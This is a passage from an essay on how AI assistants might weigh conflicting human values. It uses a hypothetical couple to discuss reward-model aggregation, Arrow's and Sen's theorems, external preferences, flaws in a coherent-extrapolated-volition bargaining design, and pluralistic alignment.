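Nora's case is the easiest. The assistant should tell her the law in a sentence or two, suggest that she check it with a solicitor, and then help with what she asked for. If she still wants to save the marriage, the false belief wasn't what kept her in it. The assistant would be steering her if it kept bringing up divorce after correcting her.

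When advising Ana, the assistant may correct her prediction about Ben and ask what she would mind most. If she asks whether she's wrong to want exclusivity, it can give her the best arguments on each side. If Ben asks for arguments to give her, it can help him write them, as long as Ana knows they come from him. It shouldn't slip them into its own replies when she later asks for advice.

Ruth's case is harder because the same circumstances that give the assistant its strongest reason to speak up also make her answers least reliable. If she says she is content, she may mean it, or she may say so because she expects her husband to read the conversation. Overruling her would make the assistant another authority that claims to know what is good for her.

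Existing models may be too cautious about questioning what people say they want. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compared models' advice with the top comments on Reddit relationship posts where readers largely agreed. The comments scored 0.87 on a measure of how often the advice was to leave, while four models scored between 0.34 and 0.57. The comments aren't necessarily better advice, because the commenters had heard only one side and wouldn't have to live with the result, and violence often gets worse when a woman tries to leave. But a model that treats a confiscated bank card as an ordinary difference of values misses a warning sign that most of those readers would notice.

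So the assistant should first ask Ruth whether anyone else can see the conversation. If it's safe to go on, the assistant can tell her that keeping her from her money and her sister is a recognised form of control, say where she could get confidential help, and ask whether she misses her sister. It needn't argue about obedience. It should also encourage her to talk to other people, because she already relies too much on one person. If she doesn't want to discuss any of this, it should still help her plan the week's meals, so that she doesn't have to earn its approval too.

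## Can conflicting terminal values be combined into one objective?

However carefully the assistant questions Ana, it may still find that she wants an exclusive marriage and Ben doesn't. Engineers usually train a system towards a single objective, so an obvious way to serve both of them is to combine their preferences into one score and pursue whatever scores highest. Any rule that does this is a form of aggregation.

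### Ratings without a common unit

Suppose Ana and Ben each rate three outcomes from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Ben has become so unhappy that he now rates an exclusive marriage no higher than separation.

| | Exclusive | Separation | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ben, from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Sum** | **1** | **0.5** | **1** |
| Ana, equal variance | 2.45 | 1.22 | 0 |
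| Ben, equal variance | 0 | 0 | 2.12 |
| **Sum** | **2.45** | **1.22** | **2.12** |

If we stretch both scales to run from 0 to 1, we assume that the gap between best and worst matters equally to both people, and the result is a tie. Another convention gives everyone's ratings the same variance, a measure of spread around the average, by dividing each person's ratings by their standard deviation, which is 0.41 for Ana and 0.47 for Ben. Exclusive marriage then wins, though neither of them has changed a preference.

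The difference comes entirely from how Ana and Ben rate separation, which neither of them puts first. Ana rates it exactly halfway between her best and worst options, so her ratings have the smallest possible spread and get the largest boost. If Ben also rated it halfway, the tie would return, so he has a reason to report that rating whether or not it's true.

Utilities have no common unit, so neither convention is correct. Ana's 0.5 means that separation is as good to her as a coin toss between an exclusive and an open marriage. If we multiply all her ratings by ten, separation gets 5, which is still halfway between 0 and 10. She makes the same choices as before, so we can't tell from her choices which multiple is right. But exclusive marriage now beats open marriage by 10 to 1 in the sum.

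In a reward model, a one-point lead always gives the better answer the same chance of being picked. Using those points as a common unit for different people's preferences makes a person who chooses more consistently appear to care more. If Ana answers at once while Ben agonises and wavers, her preferences get more weight than his.

People do compare how strongly different people feel. A parent can often tell that one child minds moving house more than another by how much sleep each loses or what each would give up to stay. But someone has to judge how much weight to give those signs, and a designer who adds up people's ratings has made that judgement, even if nobody wrote it down.

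Multiplying people's ratings instead of adding them avoids the need for a common unit, because making Ana's ratings ten times larger makes every product ten times larger and doesn't change the ranking. It also favours options with more balanced ratings. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The sums are equal, but for two people the products are 4 and 3. However, multiplying requires a meaningful zero. If zero is each person's worst outcome, all three of Ana and Ben's options have a product of zero, since each is the worst for one of them. Bargaining between delegates also requires a baseline, which is what happens if the talks fail.

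### How a reward model picks a winner

A developer who trains a chatbot on many raters has usually chosen an aggregation rule without meaning to. Suppose raters compare three answers to Ana's question about what to tell Ben:

- **A:** Tell him the marriage has to stay exclusive.
- **B:** Try an open marriage for three months.
- **C:** The same advice as B, but clumsily written.

Of the raters, 55 per cent rank them A, B, C and 45 per cent rank them B, C, A.

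Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what standard training does with such data. They call anything that affects a rater's pick but is invisible to the reward model "hidden context", and the rater's identity is one example. They proved that training ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that takes its name from the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. To find an answer's count, we take the share of raters who prefer it to each of the others and average those shares. Adding them gives the same order:

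| | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.00 | – | 0.45 |

B wins easily, although 55 per cent of raters prefer A to B. Without C, A wins by 0.55 to 0.45.

The proof is short. Training stops when no small change to any score would improve the fit. At that point, each answer $y$ satisfies

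$$\text{average over } z \text{ of } \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_y-r_z)}} \;=\; \text{average share of raters who prefer } y \text{ to } z$$

The left side is the win rate that the model predicts for $y$ against the other answers, and it rises with $r_y$. So the answer with the higher actual average win rate must have the higher score. In this example, the best-fitting scores put B about half a point above A, which implies that 63 per cent of raters prefer B to A, but only 45 per cent do. The model gives each answer only one score, and B's unanimous victory over C raises B's score.

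One could defend the result, because nobody ranks B last and 45 per cent rank A last. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over those with a narrower majority behind them, while its critics say it favours bland ones. But C is only a worse copy of B, and chatbots produce many paraphrases, so what the chatbot tells Ana could depend on how many versions of some advice happen to be in the training data. The survey describes a repair that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, though the designer still has to decide which answers count as near-copies.

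The rule also rewards lying. If the 55 per cent pretended to prefer C to B, B's total would fall to 0.90 and A would win.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, evenly chosen pairs and a separate score for each answer. A real reward model scores all answers with the same parameters, and can rank an answer below one that every rater likes less. Preparing the data differently can also change the winner. Many developers collect several judgements on each pair and keep only the majority's verdict. According to Halpern and colleagues, training then follows Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many pairwise contests they win. Here A wins two contests and B wins one, so a step that engineers may think of as cleaning the data leads the model to advise Ana to hold firm.

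### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that some trouble of this kind is unavoidable. He considered rules that turn people's rankings into a group ranking, and asked for four things:

- The rule gives a complete and consistent ranking, whatever rankings people submit.
- If everyone prefers X to Y, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two.
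- No one person's preferences always prevail.

With at least two people and three options, no rule can satisfy all four conditions. The Borda count fails the third, because removing C reversed the order of A and B even though nobody had changed how they ranked those two.

A majority vote on each pair of answers satisfies the third condition but fails the first. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the group's preferences form a cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that, under general assumptions about preferences, such cycles become almost certain as the number of raters grows. Raters who share much of their outlook should produce fewer cycles.

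Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only rankings. A rule that also used how much each person cared, measured on a common scale, could add up the amounts. Siththaranjan and colleagues show what is lost without this information, using the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to American colleges. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay. Suppose that mentioning the grant makes the answer one point worse for each of 80 users and fifty points better for each of the other 20. Mentioning it is better by 920 points in total, but 80 of the 100 users prefer the answer without it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no learning method is guaranteed to rank answers by their average value to people, however much comparison data it has. They also warn that favouring whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous,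 because those people may be extremists.

### Values that refuse a price

Even one person's values may not be expressible as a sum of points. Ana says that no amount of money would make up for Ben's Thursday evenings with someone else. Suppose a designer subtracts 1,000 points for the loss of exclusivity and adds 0.01 points for each pound Ana receives. Then £100,000 makes up for the loss, and by this score another pound leaves her better off. If the loss subtracts a million points instead, £100 million makes up for it. As long as every extra pound adds the same positive number of points, some amount of money will make up for the loss.

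*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to training chatbots on a weighted sum, because a high enough score for helpfulness can hide a serious breach of safety. The designer could cap the total value of money at 500 points, so that no amount of money would outweigh the certain loss of exclusivity. But a 1 per cent risk of losing it would subtract only 10 points on average, so anything over £1,000 would still outweigh that risk.

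Weighted sums can also miss compromises. Suppose Ana and Ben are choosing where to live. A house near her parents is worth 10 to her and nothing to him, a house near his work is worth 10 to him and nothing to her, and a town in between is worth 4 to each. If Ana's ratings get weight $w$ and Ben's get $1-w$, the three options score $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4. One of the first two scores at least 5 whatever the weights, so the town never has the highest score. A coin toss between the two houses would give each of them 5 on average, but they would have to live with one result and might reasonably prefer a guaranteed 4.

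A strict priority ordering instead ranks options by the most important value and uses the next only to break ties, as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before their second. Ana could then refuse any amount of money to give up exclusivity and still take the better paid of two jobs that didn't affect it. Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no single score can reproduce such an ordering when both values can vary continuously, so a reward model that outputs one number can only approximate it.

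But exact ties are rare. If a job with more travel raised the chance of an affair from 2 per cent to 2.1 per cent, Ana would have to refuse it at any salary. Baron and Leshner's experiments with tiny risks suggested that few people are so strict. Most people probably keep the risk below some limit and weigh everything else normally. Bao and colleagues recommend priority orderings or limits of this kind for hard constraints, but their small pilot study tests whether chatbots notice conflicts and missing information, not whether this remedy works.

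Ranking values by priority doesn't settle a conflict between two people who rank different values first. Suppose Ana puts exclusivity first and staying with Ben second, while Ben puts freedom first and staying with Ana second. A joint ranking has to put either exclusivity or freedom first. If it puts exclusivity first, Ben's freedom matters only in choosing between equally exclusive marriages, so Ana in effect decides alone. If the system instead treats both exclusivity and freedom as limits it may never breach, the only option left is separation. That gives Ben his freedom and keeps Ana out of an open marriage, but it ends the relationship they both wanted to keep.

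### Does every pair of options have a ranking?

A priority ordering still ranks every option against every other. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin doubted that human values allow this. He held that values such as liberty, equality, mercy and loyalty have no common measure, and that some conflicts between them can't end without the loss of something important. On this view, there are no right weights for these values, so more information wouldn't help a person find them. Spizzirri (2026) applies Berlin's view to AI in *The Specification Trap* and concludes that no consistent utility function can represent human values completely.

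People can rank things that they can't measure in the same unit. Ana may put her marriage above her career without being able to say by how much. A utility function only has to record a ranking, so the lack of a common unit doesn't rule out a single scale. To rule one out, we need options that a person can't rank at all.

Ruth Chang's work on hard choices offers such a case. Suppose Ana compares the job abroad with staying near her parents and finds neither better. If they were equally good, an extra £500 a year should be enough to make her go, but with the extra money she still finds neither better. So the job seems to be neither better than staying, nor worse, nor equally good. Assigning each option a number can't represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Chang thinks the options are still comparable. A dreadful job abroad would clearly be worse than staying,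 and we could improve it in tiny steps until it became the job Ana is considering. Chang finds it implausible that one tiny step would make comparison impossible, so she says that the two options are "on a par".

Ana may instead not know which option is better. The test can't distinguish parity from ignorance, because someone who was very unsure about a large difference would also ignore £500. If Ana lacks information, the assistant can look for it, but if the options are on a par, more research won't produce an answer, and the assistant should leave the choice to her.

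Economists often reply that people's choices reveal trade-offs anyway, since Ana has to either go or stay. If she pays £400 to fly home for a weekend but wouldn't pay £4,000, the visit is worth somewhere between those amounts to her. Spizzirri partly agrees, because a system that keeps several objectives separate still has to act, so it must use some implicit weighting, pick arbitrarily or ask a person. The assistant therefore can't avoid trade-offs by leaving them unstated, and working out the weights implied by its advice might show that it treats similar couples differently.

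But a choice fits many possible weights and doesn't show that Ana thought the other option was worse. If the options are on a par, she could stay this year and accept the same job next year without making a mistake either time. A model with one scale would have to treat this as noise or a change in her values. Gaps in a ranking do carry a risk. She might give up the job with the extra £500 to go home, then later leave home for the same job without the £500. She can avoid that by remembering what she gave up.

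### Keeping the disagreement in the model

If one score can't represent everyone, a reward model could at least record that people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one that predicts a range of scores for each answer. They tested it on comparisons that people had judged either by helpfulness or by harmlessness. Differences between the answers explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77 per cent on the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent on the two combined. A developer can tell from the drop that people's choices depend on something missing from the model's input.

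That version describes the scores with a bell curve, which has only one peak and so can't show two opposing groups of raters. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. For each answer, its model produces 32 scores, each refined from random noise, and these can cluster around several values. Wang, He and colleagues found that raters took opposite sides on 45.64 per cent of the pairs in one public dataset. In another, splits in the model's helpfulness scores tracked disagreement imperfectly. The scores formed separate groups for 63.2 per cent of answers that had both low and high ratings, but also for 37.6 per cent of answers whose ratings were close together.

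Wang and colleagues then average the 32 scores to train a chatbot in the standard way, which combines the camps' preferences into one number again. They also tried subtracting a penalty for spread in the scores when choosing among finished answers, which improved results by less than 0.4 percentage points on their benchmarks. On a question like Ana's, such a penalty would favour answers that nobody minds much.

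Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, instead train several complete reward models and weight them so that, for each pair of answers, the total weight of the models preferring one answer matches the share of raters who prefer it. In the example with three answers, a model that ranks them A, B, C would get weight 0.55 and one that ranks them B, C, A would get 0.45. This matches the raters' split on every pair, and removing C doesn't change the result for A and B. On four datasets, one with AI-generated scores instead of human ratings, mixtures of two to four models matched the splits on new questions more closely than any single model with fixed verdicts could.

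But many mixtures can fit the same comparisons, so a model in the mixture may not represent any real group of people. Halpern and colleagues' 2026 survey reports that asking each rater for two comparisons instead of one can, under certain conditions, reveal which views go together. A developer must also decide how to use the mixture, for example by showing Ana several answers or letting her pick a model. The 2025 paper suggests that a neutral answer may be safer on highly contested questions.

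The survey also describes "maximal lotteries", which assign each answer a probability so that no other mix of answers would beat the resulting mix on average. For the three raters whose preferences form a circle, each answer gets a third. When 55 per cent prefer A to both alternatives, the lottery always picks A, regardless of what the other 45 per cent prefer. When raters choose very reliably, the lottery's worst-case loss of average welfare is at most about half that of the Borda winner. But this guarantee assumes that everyone's ratings already lie on the same scale from 0 to 1, the same assumption that left Ana and Ben tied.

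All these methods normally give every rater equal weight, whether or not the question concerns their own lives. That is reasonable for soup recipes, but a pool of raters who judge advice on open marriage will include people like Carl, whose opinion of how strangers should live will count as much as the opinion of someone whose marriage is at stake.

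## Should a person's values about other people's lives count?

Carl thinks nobody should live in an open marriage, not even couples he will never meet. Some philosophers and economists would exclude some or all such external preferences when adding up what people want.

### The case for leaving them out

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences from external ones in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). As BLTC Research's *Preference* summarises it, a personal preference is about what I do or get, and an external preference is about what other people do or get. Dworkin argued that people have a right to equal consideration when a society distributes goods and opportunities. He thought this meant respecting their personal preferences and ignoring their external ones, because including the external ones would count some people twice.

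Suppose Ben wants a village's only hall for dancing on Thursdays, and Leo, a newcomer, wants it for chess at the same time. They care equally. Ben has ten friends who never dance but would like him to have the hall. If the village counts the friends' wishes, what Ben gets depends on what others think of him. He wins by eleven to one, so his wish in effect counts eleven times because people like him. He would lose if the same ten people disapproved of dancing.

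The economist John Harsanyi would exclude fewer preferences. In an essay reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), he argues that only a person's own preferences determine what is good for her, once we correct them for false beliefs, careless reasoning and passing emotion. But he would exclude even corrected preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He thinks we owe each other help out of general goodwill, and goodwill towards one person cannot oblige me to help him hurt another out of spite. Harsanyi still counts the spiteful man as a member of the moral community, but excludes the hostile part of his personality.

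Harsanyi's rule would exclude a neighbour's envious wish for Ben's marriage to fail, but not Carl's values, because Carl bears nobody ill will. Harsanyi knew that a more general rule was hard to state. He mentions the philosopher Leonard Nelson, who thought we need only respect people's "legitimate" interests, but regrets that Nelson never gave a clear test of legitimacy.

James Mirrlees, another economist in the collection, suggests ignoring someone's distress about what another person reads if the distressed person "could just decide not to be unhappy" about it. Carl could perhaps stop minding about strangers, though he would find it much harder with his son. But this test gives more weight to people who can't set their distress aside, so a man who lies awake over his neighbours' marriages would count for more than one who could choose not to mind.

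### What else would go

Many preferences that most of us admire are also external. A mother wants her grown son to recover from depression. A donor wants children abroad to have enough to eat. People who campaigned against slavery wanted others to stop owning slaves, and they wanted it for its own sake, just as Carl wants other people's marriages to be exclusive.

In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, the legal scholar Howard Chang (2000) separately considers moral, altruistic and antisocial preferences, and personal preferences that rest on external ones. Carl also has a preference of this last kind: he doesn't want to eat Sunday lunch with Ben's girlfriend. The preference is about his own lunch, but he would probably like her well enough if he approved of how she lived. A system that ignored this preference would be telling Carl whose company to enjoy.

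Dworkin's defenders could reply that we don't need to count the abolitionists' preferences, because the slaves wanted to be free and their own preferences count. Similarly, the son presumably wants to recover. This is a good reply when everyone affected is counted, but some of those our choices affect are not. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), for example, starts only from what existing humans would want, so it would protect animals only because some humans care how others treat them. Arbital counts this as an attraction, since a few people who strongly oppose cruelty to animals could prevent it if most others have little to gain from it. An AI that ignored external preferences would not count those people's opposition.

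Carl's view can also matter as a claim that might be true, even if it isn't added up with other people's preferences. He thinks open marriage is wrong whether or not he dislikes it, so a system that counts his conviction as one more preference misrepresents it. If he says that such marriages hurt people, someone can look for evidence, and the result shouldn't depend on how strongly he feels or how many friends agree with him.

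### Prude, Lewd and one book

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen found that external preferences cause trouble even for a rule that gives people very little liberty. He starts from a common complaint about majority voting. If you want pink walls, society should let you have them even if most people would prefer white. You should also be free to sleep on your belly even if the majority is "nosey" enough to think you must sleep on your back.

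Sen then asks for a rule that ranks a group's options and meets three conditions:

- **Liberty:** at least two people each have some pair of options that they alone decide, so the group ranks that pair as they do.
- **Unanimity:** if everyone prefers X to Y, so does the group. Economists call this the Pareto principle.
- **No circles:** whatever people's preferences are, the group's ranking never runs in a circle.

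He proved that no rule can meet all three. His example has two men, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of a pornographic book. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen's account of their motives. Prude wants nobody to read the book, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it, because he thinks his own reading is less dangerous. Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but he would enjoy corrupting Prude more.

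| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

The proof takes three steps:

1. "Lewd reads it" and "nobody reads it" differ only in what Lewd does, so Lewd decides between them. He wants to read it, so the group ranks "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it".
2. "Nobody reads it" and "Prude reads it" differ only in what Prude does, so Prude decides. The group ranks "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it".
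3. Both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so by unanimity the group does too.

The ranking now runs in a circle, and whichever option the group chooses, it ranks another one higher.

The same thing can happen when the two people decide separate matters. Suppose one person decides between A and B and ranks the four options, from best to worst, D, A, B, C. The other decides between C and D and ranks them B, C, D, A. Liberty puts A above B and C above D. Both people prefer B to C and D to A, so the group's ranking runs from A to B to C to D and back to A.

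Measuring how much each person cares on a common scale gets around Arrow's theorem, but it doesn't help here because Sen's proof doesn't involve adding anything up. The book example does require that each man care what the other reads. If Prude cared only about his own reading, he would be happy for Lewd to have the book, and the two men would no longer agree in step 3.

One response is to give up unanimity in cases like this. Sen and Williams imagine a Mr A who doesn't want to read a book, and wants even more strongly for Ms B not to read it. They argue that the stronger wish need not matter more morally, since A has a right over his own reading but not over hers. If rights can make a wish matter less in this way, an agreement made up of such wishes may not matter much either.

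### May people trade their rights?

In 1974 the philosopher Allan Gibbard gave a different reply, which keeps unanimity. People can give up a right in exchange for something. Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd promises not to. Both prefer this to Lewd reading it, which is what happens if each insists on his right. On Gibbard's account, Prude's right not to read lapses if using it would lead to an outcome he likes less. That removes step 2, so Prude reads the book.

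This seems true of many rights, since people trade away small freedoms whenever they take a job. But Prude's bargain would be hard to enforce. Once Lewd has given up the book, Prude would prefer not to read it, so somebody would have to check that he did, which would itself intrude on his liberty.

Prude and Lewd striking a bargain is also different from a planner working out that both would gain and handing Prude the book. Prude may refuse to bargain with Lewd at all, much as many of the settlers and refugees grew angrier when a peace deal included money. An AI that spots such a trade should propose it to the people concerned and let them decide.

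Gibbard's reply also suggests a reason to treat Ana and Carl differently. When Ana and Ben married, each agreed to give up other lovers on condition that the other did. Carl gave up nothing and wasn't part of the agreement. So Ana, but not Carl, has some claim to a say in how Ben spends his Thursday evenings, even though both have preferences about what Ben does. Ben can still ask Ana to release him from the agreement.

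### A parliament with an imaginary lottery

CEV would have to deal with billions of people's wishes about each other, and they can't all negotiate in person. In the version that Arbital described in 2016, each living person has a delegate in a parliament who represents what that person would want after extrapolation. The delegates bargain and then vote on what the AI should do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested a similar parliament in 2009 for someone unsure which moral theory is true, with delegates for each theory, and Toby Newberry and Toby Ord developed that idea in 2021.

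They have to bargain as if a lottery would settle the vote, so that a plan with 30 per cent of the votes would have a 30 per cent chance of winning. In fact, the AI simply counts the votes.

The imaginary lottery protects minorities. Suppose 51 delegates want one plan and 49 want another, and each delegate rates their own plan 1 and the other 0. If they expected an ordinary vote count, the 51 could ignore everyone else. If they expect a lottery weighted by votes, it is worth only 0.51 to the majority and 0.49 to the minority, so both sides would prefer a compromise that each rates 0.8. The lottery also lets a small group use its limited influence on the decision it cares about most. A few vegans, for example, could use theirs to protect animals.

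### How a few people can threaten everyone

*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) shows what the imaginary lottery does when some delegates represent people who want others to suffer. It assumes that every delegate represents their person perfectly, and that a very small number of people are fanatics who regard everyone else as heretics and want the AI to punish them as much as it can. The fanatics hold this as a sincere moral conviction, like the belief that heretics deserve eternal torture in hell, and not as a bargaining tactic. But they would accept a nearly certain lesser punishment in place of a small chance of the maximum.

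The fanatics' delegates think that even a few votes give the maximum punishment some chance of happening, so they will vote for it unless somebody offers them something better. The heretics' delegates believe in the same chance and dread it, but they can offer only their own votes for the lesser punishment. If they think a small chance of the maximum punishment is worse than a near certainty of the lesser one, they will agree to that trade, and the lesser punishment will win.

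The lesser punishment could be horrific if the AI could think of something far worse. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates a million billion minds for each heretic, designs them so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and tortures those minds.

Yudkowsky put numbers on the problem in a note he added to Arbital in 2023. Suppose that 1 per cent of people would impose an outcome worth −100 to everyone else, while the other 99 per cent would choose one worth +1. To an ordinary participant, the lottery is worth

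$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = 0.99 - 1 = -0.01$$

The participant's delegate should therefore accept any offer worth more than −0.01. The 1 per cent could demand the whole future for themselves, because getting nothing is worth 0 to the participant, which is more than −0.01.

If the worst outcome were −1,000, the lottery would be worth −9.01, so ordinary delegates would accept a guaranteed punishment worth −9 instead. If the worst outcome were only −1, the lottery would be worth 0.98 and the fanatics could extract almost nothing. Their power therefore depends on the assumption that an AI could make people much more miserable than it could make them happy. The imbalance can be smaller when fanatics make up a larger share of the group. With one fanatic in a thousand, the worst outcome must be below −999 for the lottery to be worth less than zero, but with one in five it only has to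 be below −4. A reader of Cederborg's post suggested a case of about that size, with five people, some cake, and one person who enjoys spanking the others.

The 99 per cent would have won an ordinary count, but their delegates give in to a danger that exists only in the bargaining rules.

The fanatics must also prefer a certain outcome to the lottery. If their satisfaction rose in exact proportion to other people's suffering, no deal could leave both sides better off than the lottery, so the heretics would vote for what they wanted and win. Cederborg simply stipulates that the fanatics would compromise, but this seems plausible for people who would find a 99 per cent chance of every heretic going free intolerable.

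Yudkowsky agreed that this is more than enough reason not to start the bargaining from a lottery. He added that anyone who can't reliably see such a problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV, which unenhanced humans probably shouldn't try anyway. That is a large concession from the person who proposed CEV, but it is mostly about one way of running the negotiations, which CEV doesn't have to use.

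Nobody can say how many fanatics would remain after extrapolation, and Cederborg sets that question aside. Many of them presumably hold false beliefs, so extrapolation might change their values. But the design would still reward cruelty in milder cases. Carl's delegate has little to threaten anyone with if Carl only wants fewer open marriages, but could demand far more if Carl came to want people in open marriages to suffer terribly.

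Cederborg thinks the lottery is a symptom of a deeper problem. Any AI that does "what a group wants" will adopt some preferences about Steve, an ordinary person, who will have almost no influence over which ones because billions of others outweigh him. Cederborg thinks this is a decisive reason for nearly everyone to oppose such an AI. That seems too strong, because most strangers want nothing in particular for Steve, and his lack of control over their wishes doesn't mean they will hurt him. But he is right that Steve would depend on their goodwill. A large majority might vote to disenfranchise everyone else, as Yudkowsky conceded in 2004, and that wouldn't require fanatics or a lottery.

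### Cederborg's repair

Cederborg would change which preferences count. The AI would take a preference about Steve into account only if at least one of these is true:

- the preference counts as concern for Steve's well-being;
- Steve would approve of the AI taking it into account.

The same rule would protect everyone else. On any ordinary reading, the fanatics' wish to punish Steve fails both conditions, so their delegates would have no threat to make. Cederborg presents this as one of many possible designs and doesn't claim to have worked out the details.

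The rule also helps with the book in Sen's example. Lewd's wish to corrupt Prude doesn't come from concern for him, so it doesn't count unless Prude approves. Without that wish, Lewd just wants to read the book himself, and the circle disappears. If Prude would welcome a trade like Gibbard's, his approval makes Lewd's wish count again. Prude's wish to keep the book from Lewd is harder to classify, because he may sincerely think he is protecting Lewd.

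### Carl is worried about his son

The repair clearly excludes Carl's view that strangers shouldn't live in open marriages even if it does them no harm. His view isn't concern for their well-being, and the strangers wouldn't approve of the AI counting it.

But Carl also believes that an open marriage will harm Ben. He expects Ben to end up divorced and alone, and he thinks that a man who divides his love between two women lives a worse life, however happy he feels. Extrapolation might correct his prediction about divorce and loneliness but leave the other belief, which is a view about what well-being is.

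Whether Carl's wish passes then depends on whose idea of well-being the designer uses. If it's Carl's, his wish counts, but so would the wish of a fanatic who sincerely believed that pain would save the heretics' souls. If it's Ben's, Carl's wish mostly fails, and counting concern for others adds little to what Ben would approve of anyway. The designer could also write one definition for everyone, but would then be deciding whether Carl is right about love.

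Ben's own idea of well-being seems the best of these for decisions about an adult's life. Carl's concern would still matter in some cases. Ben doesn't want to lose Ana, so if Carl has noticed that she is more unhappy than Ben realises, the AI has a reason to suggest that Ben talk to her. That reason comes from what Ben wants, and Carl's disapproval wouldn't make it stronger.

### Ana's wish is about Ben too

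The repair works less well for Ana. Her wish for Ben to be faithful is a preference about Ben, and she would have it even if he would be just as happy otherwise, so it isn't mainly concern for his well-being. Ben doesn't approve of the AI counting it either, because he is asking her to give it up. So the rule would discard what she cares about most in her marriage for the same reason it discards Carl's opinion of strangers.

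Ben also loses something if the AI ignores preferences about other people's lives, because he wants Ana to stay married to him while he sees other women, and she doesn't approve. Each of them then controls only their own conduct, so Ben may see whomever he likes and Ana may leave. This accepts Ben's view that whom he loves is his own business, even though it sets aside a wish from each of them.

We could try rewriting Ana's wish so that it is about her, as a wish not to be married to a man who has other lovers. The AI would have to count this wish, and it could help her find out whether Ben is seeing anyone and what would happen if she left. But the rewritten wish gives her a way out of the marriage, when she wanted this marriage with Ben.

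Alternatively, Ben may have approved on their wedding day. Cederborg's wording, "would approve", doesn't specify when Ben has to approve. If only his present approval counts, a promise stops mattering as soon as someone regrets it. But if his original approval counts forever, nobody could leave a marriage. A sensible version of the rule would lie in between. While they are married, Ana's wish could count as a reason for Ben to tell her the truth and to ask before he changes the terms of their marriage, but it wouldn't entitle an AI to keep him faithful against his will.

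So a rule based only on whom a preference is about can't distinguish Ana from Carl. It also has to depend on whether the two people share the thing in dispute, and on what they have promised each other. Carl and Ben share a family too, but Ben never promised his father an exclusive marriage.

### People who can't approve yet

Suppose Ana and Ben have a four-year-old daughter, Mia. Almost everything anyone wants for her, from her bedtime to her religion, is a preference about someone else's life. She can't give informed approval to most of it, and she would reject some of what she needs, such as vaccinations.

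The AI therefore has to rely mostly on concern for her well-being, and with a child it is dangerous to accept the concerned person's own idea of well-being. Many parents who believe in physical punishment presumably love their children and think that hitting them is good for them. If sincerity were enough, the AI would have to count these parents' wish, and a four-year-old can't object in the way Ben can. The AI should judge concern for a child against evidence about what happens to children.

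Carl regains some standing to object if he thinks an open marriage would upset Mia, because he is then no longer just giving his opinion of how Ben should live. He may be wrong, and Mia might be worse off with parents who stay exclusive and quarrel every night. But Ben can't answer him by saying it's nobody else's business.

The AI could instead ask what Mia would approve of once she grows up, but her answer would depend on how they raise her. If she grows up in Carl's church, she may be grateful for it at thirty, but she may be just as grateful that nobody took her to church if she grows up among Ben's friends. Since she would approve of whichever upbringing she had, the AI can't use her future approval to choose between them.

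She would probably be glad in both cases that she learned to read and that nobody beat her, so the AI could rely on those judgments. It could also give extra weight to whatever would let her change her mind later, such as knowing people who live differently from her parents. But no upbringing keeps every option open. Someone who first hears a language at twenty will rarely speak it like a native, and a child who only visits a religious community may never know what it is like to belong to it. Somebody has to make some of these choices for Mia before she can have a view, and her parents and grandfather may keep disagreeing about them even though they all love her.

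## Can a system serve people who disagree without settling the disagreement?

Ana, Ben and Carl may still disagree about marriage when Mia is old enough to have her own view. If an AI combined their preferences into one score, it would be ruling on how they should live, even if it left some of the preferences out. Several groups of researchers have proposed designs that don't need such a ruling. These researchers expect people to keep disagreeing, and ask how an AI should treat them while they do.

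### Several answers instead of one

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) criticizes standard training for aiming at an average preference and treating differences between people as noise. It defines three ways for a system to represent those differences. Suppose Ana asks whether it is wrong to want Ben to herself.

Under "Overton pluralism", named after the range of ideas the public finds acceptable, the system gives every reasonable answer. Ana would read that many people think exclusivity is what makes a marriage, that others think love shouldn't come with such a condition, and so on. Under "steerable pluralism", the system answers from whatever perspective the user requests, so it could explain how a Catholic or a libertarian would see her question. Under "distributional pluralism", it gives each answer as often as some chosen population would. If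 80 per cent of that population thought spouses owe each other exclusivity, Ana would get that answer 80 per cent of the time.

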